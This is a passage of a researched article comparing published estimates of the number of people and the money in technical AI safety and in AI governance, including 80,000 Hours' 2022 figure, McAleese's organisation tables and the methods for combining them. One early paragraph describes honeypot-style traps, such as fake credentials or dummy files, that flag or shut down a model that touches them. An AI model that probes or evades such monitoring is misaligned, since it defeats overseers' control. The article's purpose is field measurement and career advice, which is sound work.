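# How Many People and How Much Money: Estimates of Technical AI Safety and AI Governance Compared

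## What is being counted, and in what units

Benjamin Hilton's *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (December 2022) put about three quarters of the people on the technical side and the rest in governance. A similar estimate by an independent researcher in September 2025 put the technical share at little more than half.

AI safety, in the broad sense, is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people in the field do technical work on the systems themselves, and others work on the rules and institutions around them. Since about 2020, a handful of researchers, career advisers, funders and critics have tried to estimate how many people do this work and how much money it takes. Hilton made his estimate for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Some of the fall in the technical share after 2022 is probably real,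 since governments opened new offices for AI in those years. But the two estimators also used different lists of employers and made different guesses about who on those lists qualified. How much of the fall these differences explain depends on what each estimator counted.

### The two sides of the field

Technical AI safety is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the people who do it generally work as scientists or engineers at major AI companies, in universities or in independent nonprofits. One typical job is interpretability researcher, who examines the inside of a neural network to find out how it reaches its decisions and what produces dangerous behaviour. Another is engineer, who builds controls around a model. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*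 gives the example of traps, such as fake credentials or dummy files, that raise an alarm or shut the model down if it touches them.

AI governance is research, policy design, advocacy and public administration that aims to shape how people develop and use AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes many such jobs, including helping to write AI bills as a congressional committee staffer and administering export controls on advanced chips at the Department of Commerce.

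Definitions of AI governance differ in whom they include. The *AI governance* reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as the study of norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. Taken literally, that includes a researcher at a think tank but excludes both of the officials above, who practise governance rather than study it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the processes and structures by which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. This includes both officials, but also a regulator who checks a bank's credit-scoring software, because the definition isn't limited to advanced systems.

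Some work could be counted as either technical safety or governance. For example, a machine learning engineer might test a new model for dangerous capabilities so that a regulator or the company's own management can decide whether to release it. Her skills and daily work are those of a technical researcher, but her purpose is to inform a decision about AI. Reuel and colleagues call such work technical AI governance. They treat it as part of governance and distinguish it from safety research because it does not aim directly at making systems safer, though they grant that the two overlap in places. 80,000 Hours puts this work in both categories. Its career guide *Technical governance* names METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, among the places to work, while its article on power-seeking AI lists evaluations among technical safety approaches.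 The researcher of September 2025 also classified both organisations as technical.

### Heads, hours and money

The simplest unit is headcount, the number of people who do any of the work, regardless of how much time they spend on it. Another is the full-time equivalent, or FTE, which adds up working time, so two people at half time make one FTE. Suppose an institute has five engineers who work on AI safety all week and five policy researchers who divide their week evenly between AI and pandemics. Its headcount is 10 and its FTE is 7.5. The choice of unit also changes the technical share of the total, which is half by headcount (5 out of 10) and two thirds by FTE (5 out of 7.5).

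Both estimates at the start of this section are in FTE, which sounds more exact than it is because an outsider almost never knows how people divide their working time. Hilton took the number of staff and researchers a database listed for each organisation and multiplied it by a guess at how much of their work qualified.

Headcounts are taken on a single date, but spending is added up over a period, usually a year, so spending per person is easy to miscalculate in a fast-growing field. Suppose an organisation grows steadily from 10 staff in January to 20 in December and spends $200,000 a year on each. It averages 15 staff, so it spends $3 million. Dividing that by the December headcount gives $150,000 a person, which is too low, and dividing it by the January headcount gives $300,000, which is too high.

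A field's share of the people can also differ from its share of the money. 80,000 Hours warns readers considering governance that frontier AI companies pay technical staff much more than think tanks or governments pay. Technical work can also need expensive computing. If ten technical researchers cost $400,000 each and ten governance researchers cost $200,000 each, the technical side has half the people but two thirds of the money.

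Grants can also be counted either as commitments, meaning money a funder has promised, often over several years, or as disbursements, meaning money it has paid out in a given period. Suppose that in 2025 a funder promises a technical laboratory $6 million, to be paid in equal installments in 2025, 2026 and 2027, and that it also gives a governance think tank a one-year grant of $2 million every year. The technical share of its giving is 75% in 2025 and zero in the next two years by commitments, but 50% in all three years by disbursements. Both methods give 50% for the three years combined, but published figures often cover a single year, and a large grant can shift that year's split without changing what the recipients have to spend.

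A similar problem arises with public bodies, which can spend less than their budgets. If a new institute has a budget of £50 million but hires more slowly than planned, it may spend only £30 million in its first year. An estimator who uses the announced budget would overstate the year's work by two thirds, and by more if part of the money was for something else, such as helping businesses adopt AI.

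### Three boundaries

After choosing a unit, an estimator has to decide whose work to count. The most contentious choice is which risks that work must address. Hilton counted only time spent on risks that might be existential, meaning they could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. He left out what he called indirect work, the wider research on AI safety and ethics that concerns other harms, although he thought much of it seemed relevant to existential risks too. A broader count would include work on those other harms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* lists several that already exist, including racial and sexual bias in models, deepfake scams and chatbots that endanger children.

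Much research serves both ends. 80,000 Hours points out that research into why a model acts as it does could help stop a future system from seizing power and a present one from discriminating. An estimator who sorts by risk therefore has to guess at the motives of people whose papers look much alike. One reader of Hilton's post objected that its narrow count ignored many researchers whose work was "technically indistinguishable" from the work it included. A wider boundary avoids the guessing and makes the total much larger. Its effect on the split between technical and governance work is hard to predict, because it adds academic research on fairness and robustness to the technical side and consumer and data-protection regulators to the governance side.

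The next decision is which employers to include. The September 2025 total was about 1,100 FTE, which 80,000 Hours thinks may be too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly present themselves as working on AI safety. Its own guess is that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the risk that AI systems might seek power. Much of the gap comes from places that do relevant work without calling it AI safety. For example, a professor and four doctoral students who study interpretability in an ordinary computer science department add five people to a count that covers universities by topic, but none to a count of safety organisations. Counting by organisation can also make the total too high, since a listed organisation may employ people who work on something else.

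The split between technical and governance staff also depends on which employers are counted. Safety teams at AI companies consist largely of researchers and engineers, while a ministry's AI unit consists largely of policy officials. A count that includes most of the companies but few of the ministries will therefore show a more technical field than a count that does the reverse, even if both are based on the same definition of safety.

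The last question is whether to count support staff, who manage offices, run events, handle payroll and recruit. The same question applies to people in field-building, which includes training, fellowships, offices, events and regranting, and can support either technical safety or governance. Hilton left such roles out of the total of about 400 FTE and separately estimated that around 800 people worked in what he called complementary roles. That estimate was very uncertain, as he thought it 90% likely that the true number was between 2 and 2,357. He also excluded people still training for a job in the field, and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose.

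Adding the 800 would triple the total, from 400 to 1,200. The 300 technical people would fall from three quarters of the total to one quarter, but the rest could not be counted as governance, since most of them are support staff whom nobody has assigned to either side. A technical share makes sense only if support staff are either left out or divided between technical and governance work.

### Who publishes the figures, and what for

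Most of the public estimates come from a small group of people who use one another's work. Hilton, for example, based the 2022 figure partly on counts by Gavin Leech and Stephen McAleese. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record in prediction), but they were still unpublished when he mentioned them. Todd based his own estimate of how many people work on misalignment (AI systems with goals their developers did not intend) on his knowledge of the organisations involved, and was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands".

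80,000 Hours wants such numbers mainly to judge neglectedness, meaning how few people already work on a problem and so how much difference one more might make. Under that heading, an earlier edition of its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gives about 300 people, two thirds of them technical, and about $50 million spent on the worst risks in 2020, against billions spent on making AI more capable. In December 2022 Hilton raised the 300 to 400 and the two thirds to three quarters, explaining that the estimate had improved and the field had not notably grown. The work took about two days. He saw little point in spending longer, because 300 and 400 both describe a highly neglected field and the difference would not change any decision. That is reasonable if the question is whether the field is small. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know the split, since the technical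 share rose by eight percentage points with little change in the field itself.

The argument from neglectedness also needs a comparison. 80,000 Hours compares its estimate of a few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. Those figures count all staff, including accountants, so the comparable figure for AI safety in 2022 would have been closer to 1,200 than to 400, which is still small.

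Someone making this argument has a reason to define the field narrowly, since a smaller field looks more neglected. But 80,000 Hours' current guess is well above the 2025 count it cites, even though the higher figure weakens its case. The reader who objected to Hilton's narrow count thought it also did harm, by setting insiders against outsiders and implying that researchers who were becoming worried about AI did not belong.

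People choosing a career want to know, more narrowly, where their skills are scarce. 80,000 Hours tells them that governance organisations have far too few people with quantitative training. Such advice groups employers by the applicants they need, which helps explain why testing organisations appear in a guide to governance careers. This grouping suits job-seekers but may mislead someone who copies it into a table of technical and governance staff.

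Funders publish lists of their grants, and donors can use the totals to see which kind of work is short of money. Grant records leave out most company safety teams and government AI offices, because these seldom apply for grants. The advisers are also not entirely separate from the funders. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds work on AI risk.

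Some critics have reason to prefer a low count, and others a high one. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column, argues that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that the companies' investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside what they spend on more powerful systems. She defines harm broadly, including factual errors and damage to mental health, but she counts only the AI companies' staff. Her argument is stronger when companies describe fewer people as safety staff. A critic who suspects that a few wealthy donors have too much influence over AI policy has reason to prefer a high total. Counting every fellowship and think tank the donors have paid for raises that total, as does reporting multi-year commitments in full in the year they are promised.

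## Counting people by listing organisations

One way to measure a field is to list its organisations, guess how many people at each do the relevant work, and add up the guesses. Stephen McAleese, the independent researcher who made the September 2025 estimate, has done this twice. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The non-technical category includes strategy research, forecasting and advocacy as well as AI governance. Both posts include the list of organisations, so readers can redo the sums and dispute individual rows, as a number of them have.

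### From a web search to a total

For the 2025 list, McAleese looked for organisations using ordinary web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with research mentors, also shared data. McAleese then looked at the organisations' websites, team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the FTEs for each. He entered the guess in a spreadsheet with the organisation's founding year, any closing year, and a category such as interpretability or advocacy.

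Each guess combines the number of people an organisation employs with the share of their work that is AI safety. The share determines the result at a large company or a broad university centre, but hardly matters at a small institute devoted to AI safety, where it is close to one. For the AI companies, McAleese used research agendas and papers to infer which teams were probably behind them.

The 2022 procedure was more formal. McAleese ranked the kinds of evidence, with staff pages at the top and LinkedIn at the bottom, and gave every row a 95% interval and a confidence rating. For DeepMind, he collected the papers tagged as safety research and counted their distinct authors. He also included a catch-all row of 80 technical people, covering independent researchers, students and trainees. To fill it, he went through about six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety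 research, and removed anyone who worked at a listed organisation. He had counted forum authors less carefully in an earlier draft, until a reader pointed out that many of them already appeared under their employers.

The 2022 rows add up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, 363 in all. Rounding to 300 and 100 added 37 people, a tenth of the total. McAleese calculated ranges of 99 to 558 for technical researchers and 41 to 203 for non-technical researchers by adding up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. This method is right only if all the guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the technical range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. The right width is probably in between, because a shared mistake, such as defining safety research too broadly, would shift many rows the same way. The 2025 tables don't include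 ranges.

### The 2025 tables

As first published, the 2025 post had 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, of which 620 were at organisations still active, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. These are some of the rows:

| Organisation | Table | Founded | Category | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Technical | 2010 | Miscellaneous | 30 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Technical | 2016 | Reinforcement learning safety | 10 |
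| Anthropic | Technical | 2021 | Interpretability | 40 |
| MATS | Technical | 2021 | Miscellaneous | 20 |
| Epoch AI | Technical | 2022 | AI forecasting | 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical | 2023 | Evaluations | 50 |
| Luthien | Technical | 2024 | AI control | 1 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Non-technical | 2016 | Research | 25 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Non-technical | 2018 | Governance | 40 |
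| Epoch AI | Non-technical | 2022 | Forecasting | 20 |
| Pause AI | Non-technical | 2023 | Advocacy | 20 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-technical | 2023 | Governance | 25 |
| European AI Office | Non-technical | 2024 | Governance | 50 |

More than half of the technical rows list five FTEs or fewer, while the ten largest account for nearly half of the technical total. Someone checking the count should start with those ten. If they are all 20% too low, the total is short by nearly 60 people, about the same shortfall as leaving out a dozen groups of five.

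The rows in the technical column add up to 649, not 645, and those for active organisations to 624, not 620. McAleese also gave 68 active organisations, though he had marked three of the 70 as closed. A larger error is that Apart Research, which runs hackathons and research projects, appears twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. When a reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers, McAleese replied that it was a mistake. He later merged them into one row of 30. That is neither of the original numbers nor their sum, which suggests that an organisation's website only loosely constrains an estimate of its staff.

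The revised technical rows add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 at active organisations, which matches the revised text. The table still shows the old total of 645, and merging the Apart rows leaves 69 organisations, but the text gives 70. The 45 non-technical rows add up correctly to 489 FTEs. McAleese raised these figures to 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in the revised text but left the old table in the post, so readers can't see where the 11 extra FTEs come from.

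None of this changes the total by more than a few percent. The breakdown by category is less reliable. McAleese named miscellaneous research, safety of large language models and interpretability as the three largest categories by both organisations and FTEs. That is true for organisations, but evaluations rank third by FTEs, with 100, all at METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute. The active groups in the language-model category have 82. Each row has only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's technical FTEs count as interpretability.

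The technical count includes some organisations that mainly do field-building. MATS has 20 FTEs there, Constellation, a research centre and shared office in Berkeley, has 18, and the London Initiative for Safe AI and related programmes have 10. Together they make up 8% of the active technical total. McAleese did not specify whether the 20 at MATS are staff or trainees, who do technical research but stay for only a few months. In 2022 he put trainees in the catch-all row.

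Six organisations appear in both tables: Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and DeepMind. Together they account for 180 FTEs, about a sixth of the total. This isn't double counting if the two tables count different people. MIRI, for example, has 10 FTEs in a technical row that ends in 2024 and 5 in an advocacy row that starts the same year, so its change of work looks like one organisation closing and another opening. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is harder to judge because it has 5 FTEs under "AI forecasting" in the technical table and 20 under "forecasting" in the other, with nothing to distinguish the two kinds of forecasting.

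### The growth curves

McAleese also used the spreadsheet to estimate how fast the field has grown. He had no staff numbers for past years, so he assumed that every organisation had as many staff as in 2025 from the year it started until it closed. DeepMind, with 30 technical FTEs in 2025, is therefore also counted as having 30 in 2010. He added up the organisations active in each year and fitted a curve to the yearly totals.

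For the technical side an exponential curve fitted best. Such a curve has the form N × (1 + g)^t, where N is the starting number, g the yearly growth rate and t the number of years. McAleese found g to be 24% for organisations and 21% for FTEs, so that organisations double about every 3.2 years and FTEs about every 3.6. For the non-technical side a straight line fitted well, though growth seemed to speed up around 2023. Applying the same assumption to the rows of the revised post gives these totals:

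| Year | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 10 |
| 2016 | 108 | 84 |
| 2020 | 154 | 227 |
| 2022 | 386 | 294 |
| 2025 | 604 | 489 |

The early totals are too high. A reader remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the model estimated about 50. McAleese agreed and attributed the error to the assumption that each organisation's staff numbers stayed constant. He suggested that assuming steady growth from one person might be more realistic, but this would be inaccurate for organisations that grow fast and then level off.

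Because of this assumption, the curve shows when organisations started, weighted by their current size, and misses growth within them. Another reader compared the 21% with the growth of the companies that build AI, such as OpenAI's rise from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and concluded that safety research was growing more slowly than the rest of AI. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't support it, because McAleese's method assumes that OpenAI has had 15 technical safety staff in every year since 2016.

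McAleese added in the revision that the linear models for the non-technical side describe growth of about 30% a year. A linear model has no constant percentage rate, because it adds the same number each year to a growing total. The 30% does match the compound rate from 10 FTEs in 2010 to about 500 in 2025. But the 2010 figure consists entirely of ten governance staff at DeepMind, which can hardly have had that many in its first year. Between 2020 and 2025 the table implies growth of 17% a year on the non-technical side and 31% on the technical side, which reverses the order of the published rates.

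The technical curve seems to flatten towards the end, but this is poor evidence that the field is slowing down. New organisations are usually small, and some are too obscure to find, so the most recent years in a list like this will nearly always look weak. When one reader suggested that the curve was beginning to form an S, McAleese answered that it was only September and that organisations still to be founded in 2025 were missing. His list does have only five technical groups from that year, with 24 FTEs. But the slowdown starts before 2025, since the 10 technical groups he dates to 2023 have 136 FTEs and the 15 he dates to 2024 have 83.

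### Comparing 2022 with 2025

In his first post, in 2022, McAleese fitted growth of 28% a year for technical researchers. Extending that curve to 2025 gives 484, which is 22% below the 620 he first counted and 20% below his later count of 604. Most of the gap comes from the starting figure. At 28% a year, a forecast of 484 implies about 230 researchers in 2022, but his headline figure was 300. He had fitted the curve to a shorter version of the list, whose rows add up to 237. Starting from 300, the same growth rate gives 629 in 2025.

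The two lists don't cover the same field, so comparing them doesn't show how good the forecast was. In 2022 McAleese counted work that reduces existential risk and excluded problems such as AI bias. In 2025 he included organisations "focused on or making significant contribution to" work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), and told a reader that the technical groups covered misuse as well as misalignment. The later non-technical table also includes organisations with a much broader remit, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which studies how data and AI affect society.

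The non-technical total rose by 403, from 86 to 489, and almost a third of that rise comes from listing organisations that already existed. Thirteen organisations that existed by 2022 but had no row in the first non-technical table account for 128. Rows that McAleese dates to 2023 or later account for another 195. The 12 organisations in both tables went from 76 to 166, and a catch-all row of 10 disappeared, for a net rise of 80. Some of the growth at those 12 is also doubtful, since the Leverhulme Centre, a research centre at Cambridge, went from 4 to 25.

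McAleese also found 45 researchers whose Google Scholar profiles were tagged "AI governance" in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. This count doesn't depend on which organisations he listed, and it rose by about as much as the total in his table. But it does depend on how fashionable the label is, because a lawyer who has already studied automated decisions for ten years can add the tag at any time.

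Projecting the longer list's 2025 rows back to 2022 gives a technical share of 57% in that year, not three quarters. Much of the apparent fall since 2022 would then come from differences in which organisations were listed. However, the projection is crude: it gives the Centre for the Governance of AI 40 people in 2022, when McAleese had counted 10, and it makes the field only 40% technical in 2020, which is hard to believe.

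A reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had also risen between the posts. His figure for 2016 went from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The reader thought McAleese kept discovering people who had already worked on safety for years. If so, he was probably still missing many, and the true number in 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than his count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

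McAleese replied that the list had grown, but also that he had changed the model. The 2022 model assumed that organisations grew steadily to their current size, while the new one assumes they were that size from the beginning. The change of model explains nearly all of the revision for 2016, because 104 of the 108 FTEs in the new figure belong to organisations that were already on the 2022 list. The reader's explanation fits 2022 better. The later table has about 140 technical FTEs at groups that existed by 2022 but had no row in the earlier table, whose catch-all row allowed for only 80 people.

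### Objections from people on the list

McAleese also published *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the EA Forum, where staff from some of the listed organisations commented. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, objected, like 80,000 Hours, that the count covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. He expected the work left out, especially in universities, to outweigh the overcount from including staff who work on other things.

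McAleese agreed and said his list would leave out, for example, a language-model researcher who splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The CHAI researcher answered that he also meant people who work on safety more or less full time without calling it safety. Part-timers are hard to count even when an estimator knows where they work, but a search for papers on safety topics can find full-time researchers outside the listed organisations. McAleese said he might add a category for others. The 2022 count had such a category, and its 80 people made up 29% of the technical total. The 2025 count has only two technical rows for individuals, with one FTE each.

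The same critic pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call their work AI safety. Of the 69 technical rows in the revised table, only one is for a group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The critic also suggested looking at American university programmes in "responsible AI" and asked McAleese to publish the rules he had used. Whether those programmes belong depends on the definition of AI safety. Another reader was surprised that three policy organisations were missing, Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese replied that he had never come across them and would work on including them. Since the search missed these three, it probably missed others.

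The CHAI researcher called McAleese's figure of 10 for CHAI a major undercount and put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs. Earlier estimates for CHAI suggest how uncertain the other rows are. In 2022 one reader thought that perhaps six people there did recognisable alignment research. McAleese went through the website, found 8 researchers, 21 graduate students and 11 interns, and lowered his estimate from 30 to 25, partly because he doubted that all 40 were full time. Three years later he entered 10. CHAI has a public staff page and a fairly clear purpose, yet careful people got counts from 6 to 40, depending mainly on whether they included students.

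A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre, by contrast, suggested that its count of 25 FTEs was too high. The researcher said that these staff covered a wide range of work on AI ethics, governance and the humanities, and that maybe a quarter of it concerned the governance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on a large scale). That would be about 6 people, close to the 4 that McAleese had entered in 2022. The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, and asked why the table covered governance staff at DeepMind but not at every other leading AI company. (The table has a row for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.) McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower the Leverhulme figure.

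Both corrections come from people who work at the organisations concerned, so they are better evidence than a guess from a website. Neither correction should be extended to the whole table, because CHAI's figure was too low by almost half, Leverhulme's was too high by a factor of four, and nobody has checked most of the other rows this way.

### A larger count in 2026

In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to map the whole field again. The contractor spent several weeks trying to find every organisation that works on AI safety through research, policy or training, and to determine or estimate each one's headcount and yearly spending. Almost all the information came from public sources. MATS owns the data, and the contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later in the year. The contractor has published some personal observations as *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026).

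A few of them can be checked against McAleese's tables. The contractor found that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, had 34 employees. McAleese does not list it, though at that size it would be his third-largest non-technical organisation. He does list the China AI Safety and Development Association, with 10 FTEs. According to the contractor, this is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own, so any people included in the 10 presumably work for its members and may already be counted under those employers.

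The contractor also found problems that get worse as the list gets longer. Some people appear several times, such as one funder who held senior positions at four organisations, apparently because people who finance a new group often become its advisers or directors. Other people are missing, including the contractor, who worked on AI safety for weeks but was not on any organisation's staff list. Web searches also turn up many abandoned sites with a mission statement and a contact address but no sign of activity. Assigning one or two FTEs to each of them inflates the estimate.

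Organisations that serve several causes are even harder to count. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, pays living stipends to some researchers and helps a large funder administer grants. Some of this work has nothing to do with AI, and an estimator can easily count the initiative's money and the people it supports twice, because they may also appear under the groups it serves. Non-Trivial, which gives young people mentors and scholarships for research on global problems, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI risk. An estimator can count that fraction of its staff, but the contractor found it odd to say that the field of AI safety includes a fifth of a scholarship programme, and expected such cases to become far more common.

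## Combining several counts into one estimate with a range

Someone with several counts of the same field can combine them instead of making another list. Hilton did this in 2022 to reach an estimate of about 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000.

Hilton applied his rule of counting only direct work on existential risks to three sources: a public database called AI Watch, an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech that included university researchers, and McAleese's 2022 list. From each he derived a mean and a 90% interval for both sides of the field. The totals, the shares and the last row of this table follow from his figures:

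| Source | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 | 56% |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 | 85% |
| McAleese 2022, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 | 77% |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 | 74% |

The AI Watch figure includes 70 more governance people and 71 fewer technical people than McAleese's, so the two sources differ a good deal on the field's makeup, even though their totals are only one person apart.

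### The AI Watch database

Issa Rice started AI Watch in October 2017 to track the people and organisations in AI safety. It has no firm rules for inclusion, but Rice generally looks for original public work on the subject, and a couple of blog posts can be enough. The database also includes office managers. If an organisation deals with global catastrophes in general, Rice tries to find the staff who work on AI and, failing that, adds everyone. The same goes for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Adding everyone probably inflates the technical count for companies and the governance count for broad research institutes.

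AI Watch also has gaps. Rice says that most of the missing people are independent researchers, former staff and interns, and that many start and end dates are missing too. Without an end date, someone who left in 2020 may still look like a current employee in the 2022 staff count that Hilton used. One reader of McAleese's 2022 post searched the database and could not find the Alignment Research Center, Conjecture, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI. The first three do technical work, so gaps like these may be one reason AI Watch gives the lowest of the three technical figures.

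Hilton corrected for some of this by judging each organisation separately. The correction was large, since AI Watch already listed 778 people in 2020, many of them inactive or concerned with other risks, and Hilton's figure for 2022 is 347 FTEs. His estimate depended at least as much on his judgement of who qualified as on the list.

### Taking the geometric mean

Hilton combined the three sources by taking their geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work this is the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267, or about 312. For governance it is the cube root of 151 × 100 × 81, or about 107. The total is 419 people, 74% of them technical, which rounds to the published figures of 400 people and three quarters technical.

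A geometric mean suits guesses that tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed number of people. If one person puts a field at 100 and another at 400, the geometric mean is 200, which is twice the lower guess and half the higher one. The ordinary mean is 250, which is closer in proportion to the higher guess. With ordinary means, Hilton would have got 348 technical and 111 governance people, about 40 more in total than he did. Nearly all of the difference is on the technical side, where Leech's 580 is far above the other two figures.

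The order of the steps also matters a little. Averaging each side first and then adding gives 419, while taking the geometric mean of the three totals gives 435. The first method is better because the parts then sum to the whole.

Hilton weighted the three sources equally, although some are much less certain than others. For technical work, the upper end of Leech's interval is 15 times the lower end, compared with 7 times for AI Watch and 5 times for McAleese. A common alternative is to give more precise sources more weight. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance on a logarithmic scale gives 276 people in technical work and 104 in governance, a total of 380 and a technical share of 73%, so equal weighting makes little difference here.

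### Where the range comes from

Hilton combined the intervals by assuming that each estimate was approximately lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution never falls below zero and has a long tail on the high side. The true number is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. This is a sensible assumption for a field's size, which can't be negative but might be several times larger than anyone thinks.

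The estimate of 400 is much closer to 200 than to 1,000 because the range is lognormal. The middle of a lognormal interval is the geometric mean of its ends, here about 447, rather than the arithmetic mean, 600.

The same rule provides a check on the headline figure. The middles of the three technical intervals are 202, 481 and 246, and their geometric mean is 288. The same calculation for governance gives 109. The total is 397, even closer to 400 than the sum of the means. Not all of Hilton's means fit a lognormal curve, since a lognormal mean is always above the middle of its interval and the AI Watch mean of 196 is below it. This evidently makes little difference to the total.

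The width of the combined interval depends on whether the three sources share the same errors. If their errors are unrelated, an overestimate in one often offsets an underestimate in another. The combined spread is then one third of the square root of the sum of the squared individual spreads, all measured on the logarithmic scale. That gives about 156 to 533 for technical work and 65 to 182 for governance. If the three estimates are always too high or too low together, the errors don't cancel, and each end of the combined interval is the geometric mean of the three corresponding ends, which gives 101 to 818 for technical work and 45 to 265 for governance.

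The two sides together total about 220 to 715 if the sources are independent and about 150 to 1,080 if they aren't. The published interval has a lower end close to 220 and an upper end close to 1,080.

The wider range is probably more accurate, because the sources overlap. Leech, McAleese and Rice all started from mostly the same well-known organisations, and Leech used AI Watch as one of several indications of the field's size. A laboratory unknown in these circles will be missing from all three counts, and averaging them won't correct for that. Hilton also decided which work qualified in each count, so if he was too strict about, say, research on the robustness of models, he was presumably too strict in all three.

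Hilton expected the errors in the estimate to roughly cancel out. That is reasonable for errors about single organisations, which can go either way, but not for errors that come from a shared source or definition.

Hilton meant the interval to cover uncertainty both about how many people work at each organisation and about which of several plausible meanings of "working directly on existential risk" is the right one. Someone who has already settled on a definition should want a narrower interval, probably with a different centre. A later count above 1,000 under a broader definition doesn't show that the interval was wrong.

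### Academics outside safety organisations

Of the three estimates, only Leech's was designed to include university researchers who don't belong to the AI safety community. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) argued that AI safety was less neglected than 80,000 Hours and others had suggested, because some ordinary academic work is relevant to it and academia is enormous.

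Leech started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated what fraction of their work was relevant to controlling very advanced systems. The formula is:

relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with the safety of current systems, or short-term safety. SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Research on transparency, for example, may help with capabilities, short-term safety and long-term safety.

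Suppose, for illustration, that there are 90,000 academics, that C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The relevant fraction is then 0.4% plus 0.2%, or 0.6%, which is 540 people. If SL is 20% instead, the estimate doubles to 1,080, because SL appears in both terms. Nobody has measured SL, and researchers in the field disagree about whether it is substantial or close to zero. Leech said that none of the parameters were obvious and warned readers not to trust the model's mean values.

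Leech then assumed that a unit of this adjacent academic work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the 540 in the illustration to 108. This discount makes sense for Leech's question of how much academia contributes, but not for a headcount, because all 540 academics still spend their time on the research. A total that adds discounted academics to undiscounted staff of safety organisations is neither a number of people nor a number of FTEs.

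Several readers thought the discount should be larger. One guessed that the safety community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and argued that people trying to do something else would rarely solve the core problems of alignment. Another pointed out that nobody would say animal welfare is well staffed just because many academics study animals. Leech agreed that value would be a better measure and said headcount was easier to get. These are good objections if the aim is to judge how neglected the field is, but they don't help estimate the number of researchers.

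Hilton reused the estimate's structure, changed the relevant proportion of computer science to fit the narrower definition, and added an allowance for relevant academics in other subjects. The technical figure was 580, which is 313 more than in the McAleese row and 384 more than in the AI Watch row. If academics account for the whole gap in either case, they amount to between 0.3% and 0.5% of Leech's computer scientists. Counting one more in every thousand as relevant would add roughly 90 people, almost as many as the revision from 300 to 400 added.

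Including the academics also raises the technical share. Leech's pool consists of computer scientists, so nearly all the people it adds are technical. The governance side has no equally large pool of lawyers, economists and political scientists, and its adapted figure of 100 lies between the other two. Without Leech's estimate, the geometric means are 229 technical and 111 governance people, a total of 340 and a technical share of 67%. Those figures are close to the 300 people and two thirds that 80,000 Hours had published before. The increase from two thirds to three quarters may therefore be due in large part to a rough guess about universities.

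### Counting papers instead of people

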